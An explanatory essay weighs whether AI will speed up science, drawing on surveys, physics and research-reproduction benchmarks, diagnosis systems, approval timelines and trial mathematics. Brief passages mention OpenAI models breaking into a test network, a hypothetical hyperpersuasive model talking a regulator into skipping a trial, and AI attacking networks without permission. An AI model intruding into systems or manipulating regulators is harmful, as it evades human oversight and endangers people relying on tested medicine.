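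Her historical evidence is Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research has fallen for decades, although scientists' tools have become vastly more powerful. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips. If better science were enough, she reasons, the number should have risen. She also cites "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. The scientists behind it have the scientific knowledge to repeat it for the next child, but they can't easily do so because of manufacturing costs, which regulation partly drives up.

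Baby KJ is a better example than Eroom's law, because the science had already worked once. Eroom's law may instead reflect that researchers found the easy drugs first, in which case each new one takes more thought and intelligence has become scarcer. Teslo herself notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade. She credits this partly to better knowledge, as genetics has helped researchers predict which drugs will work, and partly to a shift towards cancers and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

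Teslo's title would also suit Wang's argument, but they disagree about whether the remaining obstacles will be overcome. Teslo compares medicine to housing. People have known how to build better homes for decades, yet housing costs more than ever because, she argues, political will is lacking. Wang doesn't list political will as an obstacle, and it doesn't clearly fit any of his three categories.

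In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, grants even more than Wang claims. The paper supposes that AI outperforms people at almost all the scientific work a computer can handle, at greater speed and lower cost, and asks what would then limit science. DeBardeleben's answer is that science would still be limited by choosing which questions deserve resources, getting access to the physical world, working out which claims the evidence supports, and having an institution that can take responsibility for the decision. DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that very capable agents would make the choosing and checking easy too, but replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution.

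Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, reports that only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb that Wang called a homework problem. Mukunda also gives a reason to expect AI's progress to slow. People apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, so the remaining problems are those where intelligence is worth less. Curing cancer is one of these problems, because experiments on living systems take years.

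### What scientists say is slowing them down

The largest attempt to measure this is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combines 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. It sorts all three by scientific task to show which parts of research people use AI for.

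The researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

This is roughly what Wang would predict, but the survey has several weaknesses. The team recruited respondents through online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent AI users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The hours saved are the respondents' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about theirs. Codreanu told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the team didn't examine the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If they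 are mostly poor, that would suggest that models generate more ideas than they can judge, which is a different problem from a shortage of laboratory time.

Fewer than half of the researchers surveyed also said their bottleneck had moved, and the new bottlenecks varied. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and even in the physical sciences and engineering, only about a third did.

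Checking AI's work may be one bottleneck. Of the researchers who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. Somebody who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five. More reliable models would presumably need less checking, so part of this bottleneck is a limit of the models themselves. But in laboratory sciences, checking often means running an experiment, and Codreanu doesn't expect clinical testing or replication to go away however good the models get.

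OpenAI's data show a similar concentration on desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the response. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is not surprising because all the scientists had signed up for an OpenAI plan for researchers.

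### A physics calculation and an unknown enzyme

Theoretical physics requires few experiments, so it is a useful test of what AI can do when experiments aren't a bottleneck. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts around the world. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day, and a physicist from a neighboring specialty much longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of about $2.30. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

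They ran each model only once, so the score could have been slightly different on another run. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, although many depend on formulas from specialist papers, so it must have learned much of the literature in training. The best models no longer lack written know-how in this field.

Yet AI agents working on their own haven't produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend an existing result. A concrete calculation comes late in a project, after somebody has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and found a solvable version. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that physicists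 find dull. The team couldn't quantify this and says others may have had different experiences. If it's right, agents lack a physicist's taste rather than access to a laboratory, and that taste is either unwritten know-how or a kind of intelligence.

In biology, by contrast, a model can finish its part of the work before anyone knows what it has found. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September that its biology laboratory had used Claude agents to find an unusual DNA pattern in the genomes of viruses. The pattern belongs to a CRISPR-like system of enzymes, and in early October nobody yet knew what it does.

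People disagree about how much credit Claude deserves, but either way somebody has to make the enzymes, put them into cells and see what happens. With CRISPR itself, 20 years passed between the first sighting of the repeated DNA in 1987 and the 2007 experiment that showed it protects bacteria from viruses. Better tools should make the wait much shorter this time, but a database search can't replace testing the enzymes in cells.

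Protein design falls in between, because the lab test is fairly quick. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. Designing one from scratch used to take months per target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed them in sessions of up to 48 hours, choosing where to bind, running existing design programs and screening the candidates. The longest sessions could use up to 12,500 hours of chip time. A binder that works in a test tube is still years from being a medicine. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests designed proteins, concluded from its own case study that Claude is at least an expert at operating the design tools but can't yet cure diseases.

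Agents struggle with the later stages of scientific work even when they don't need a laboratory. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 tasks in which an agent tries to reproduce published research from different disciplines. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the 90% threshold on only 13 of them. Across the models, average scores were about 62% for both modeling and execution, but 43% for validation, which involves reproducing a paper's key results and showing that they hold up. Because the agents didn't have to wait for lab experiments, some of the apparent experimental bottleneck is probably a weakness in judging evidence, as it was in AI research.

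### From the right diagnosis to routine care

One of the most striking results in Wang's favor comes from medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis, on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated versions of the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The best version of MAI-DxO was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the physicians, who weren't allowed to use reference materials.

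Most of this ability seems to come from the underlying models. MAI-DxO prompts a model to act as a panel of doctors who debate which test to order. A cheaper version of the panel cut the cost of tests by about 70% compared with OpenAI's o3 working alone, but raised accuracy only from 79% to 80%.

The comparison is unfair to the doctors. A physician with a baffling patient would normally look things up or call a specialist, and few doctors see many cases as strange as the ones a journal prints. Those cases also end with a known diagnosis, whereas many patients get better before anyone finds out what was wrong. But the gap is large, and a shortage of reasoning is probably not the main thing keeping MAI-DxO out of hospitals.

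IDx-DR is a useful precedent for how long the remaining steps take. It looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, and in 2018 it became the first AI system that American regulators allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its main trial enrolled 900 patients between January and July 2017 (Abràmoff et al., 2018). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the system in April 2018 after a review of about three months. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did not set a national payment rate until January 2022. The last step is becoming ordinary practice, which takes research findings 17 years on average, according to a much-quoted estimate by Balas and Boren (2000). That figure is a rough one for medical research in general and may not apply to software.

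| Step | Time it has taken elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Testing on real patients | About six months to enroll the IDx-DR trial |
| A regulator's permission | About three months for IDx-DR |
| Payment by insurers | Nearly four years after authorization for IDx-DR |
| Connection to patient records and test ordering | No good general figure |
| Staff training, and rules on who is liable for errors | No good general figure |
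| Routine use | 17 years, for medical research in general |

Some of these steps can overlap, and software that only advises a doctor can sometimes avoid the regulator's review. The longest measured delay for IDx-DR was over payment and had little to do with intelligence.

MAI-DxO would probably take longer to test than IDx-DR, because IDx-DR looks for one common condition and MAI-DxO is supposed to recognize almost anything. If a disease affects one in 10,000 clinic patients, researchers would need to follow about 100,000 patients to see ten cases, and ten cases are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. They could use old records instead, but those contain only the tests that a doctor ordered at the time.

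Patients can also skip most of the list by describing their symptoms to a chatbot. That needs no insurer or hospital contract, and much of the benefit may first reach people this way. But MAI-DxO reached its diagnoses partly by ordering tests, and patients can't order tests like biopsies from home.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They rank AI with the industrial revolution, and the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. But they argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change, and that safety requirements slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. They want policymakers to aim mainly for resilience, society's ability to cope with unforeseen harms.

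The history of IDx-DR fits this view well. Teslo's own example of China, though, suggests that the pace of institutions can change a lot. Chinese biotechnology companies now account for more than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, compared with none a decade ago, and she offers this as evidence of what faster trials can do. If she's right about the cause, a country can remove a large part of the medical bottleneck by policy. But the change took China about ten years, and Wang thinks the next ten will be decisive.

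An employee of an AI company told Teslo over dinner that political resistance needn't last, because AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". He said it already beats professional debaters on some benchmarks. A model might persuade a legislature to fund more trials, but if it persuaded a regulator to skip one, nobody would know whether the drug worked.

Slow institutions are also relevant to Wang's fear about control, because when a hospital takes years to adopt a system, people have years to notice what is wrong with it. This protection is much weaker where AI can act without anyone's permission, such as in an attack on a computer network.

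### Can models supply their own know-how and connections?

Wang could best reply that the obstacles may shrink as models help to remove them. Decent evidence supports this where the obstacle is missing software. In a post on Anthropic's website, Laura Luebbert describes asking several research agents to fetch genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use for surveillance and to design diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When her team gave them a retrieval program called gget virus, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

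The models stayed the same and only the tool changed, so plumbing was the limit. People built this tool, but it is ordinary software that coding agents can now write, and OpenAI's models built or repaired their own tools when they broke into the Zero Energy test network. Companies are also supplying many connections at once. R&D World reports that Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, comes with more than 60 scientific databases and connectors. Adaptyv Bio says that just setting up a program to predict protein structures could once take hours of debugging.

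Permission is harder to automate. A hospital may refuse to share patient records because of privacy law, which better code can't change. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) suggests building secure systems for agents, modeled on OpenSAFELY, a British service that lets researchers analyze health records without giving them unrestricted access. Someone with authority over the records still has to agree to their use.

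People are also supplying AI agents with know-how, at least the part that can be written down. Google DeepMind describes "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent can follow for a particular job. A computational biologist there has turned parts of her research process into skills. A laboratory can also give its agents decades of old notebooks. Once one laboratory has written a good skill file, others can copy it in seconds.

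How much this helps depends on how much of the know-how can be written down in a file. Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research projects in eleven sciences that gives models decreasing amounts of help, from the full procedure down to only the goal and the data. Scores drop sharply once the written procedure is removed, and removing further help lowers them only a little more.

The models do much better when somebody supplies the steps, which partly supports Wang. But working out the steps from a goal is a large part of what people mean by intelligence in a scientist, so the result also poses a problem for his argument. And the procedures had to exist before anyone could supply them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. A biologist who can get a difficult cell line to grow, for example, may be unable to explain how. An agent that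 runs its own experiments might rediscover such tricks, but only as fast as it can run the experiments.

### Can experiments go faster?

There is already some evidence that AI can help choose better experiments. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a dangerous scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates based on his own reading and decades of expertise, and Google's AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. This is the kind of result that would support Wang's argument, but five drugs are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the company that built the system chose the example.

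About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If models became so good at choosing which drugs to test that this rose to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs. But each drug would still spend about seven years in trials, so one that entered them today would arrive at the end of 2033. Better choices would mostly increase the number of new drugs, while Wang's forecast is about how soon progress will happen.

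Simulations can save time directly. Mukunda says the Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and beat a rival with far more money, whose design failed at full scale. He means this as a lesson about feedback, but it also shows that a cheap substitute can replace many slow and dangerous experiments. DeBardeleben agrees that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them. But researchers first have to validate the simulation against real measurements, and they have far fewer of those for a human liver than for a wing.

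Records can occasionally replace a trial. In 2019 the FDA approved the breast cancer drug palbociclib for men based largely on health records and safety reports, because so few men get the disease that a separate trial would have been difficult. But the drug had already gone through trials in women. Records alone can mislead. For years, studies of women who chose to take hormones after menopause suggested that the hormones protected their hearts. In 2002 a trial that randomly assigned treatment to over 16,000 women found that the combination of estrogen and progestin slightly raised the risk of heart disease. The women in the earlier studies who chose hormones had been healthier to begin with. A more intelligent analyst might have suspected this, but it still took a trial to determine whether the hormones protected the heart.

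Running experiments in parallel helps up to a point. A trial that needs N patients, at s hospitals that each enroll r patients a month, takes about

T = N/(s × r) + F

months, where F is how long researchers must follow the last patient. With 2,000 patients, 50 hospitals, two patients a month at each and two years of follow-up, the trial takes 20 + 24 = 44 months. Using 200 hospitals instead cuts this to 5 + 24 = 29 months. No number of hospitals gets it below 24.

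The RECOVERY trial in Britain shows how quickly a treatment can be tested when F is small. It began enrolling patients with Covid-19 in March 2020, tested several treatments at once in hospitals across the country, and announced in June that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The researchers could move so fast because they only had to count deaths over 28 days. A drug meant to delay dementia by five years can't be tested that quickly unless somebody finds an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. More intelligence might help a lot in finding one, but confirming that the sign is reliable would still take years of patients' data.

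Robots could help laboratories run more experiments. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories, and several companies are building their own. But James Zou of Stanford University, who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that these laboratories can still automate only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly some chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. DeBardeleben likewise expects them to help most where samples and procedures are standard. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in faster science, concedes that "the lab sets the pace" for much of science and that cells need time to grow.

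The Covid-19 vaccines are probably the best precedent for Wang's optimism. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Together they compressed years of work into eleven months, so a determined society can supply experiments far faster than usual. But a superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by only two days.
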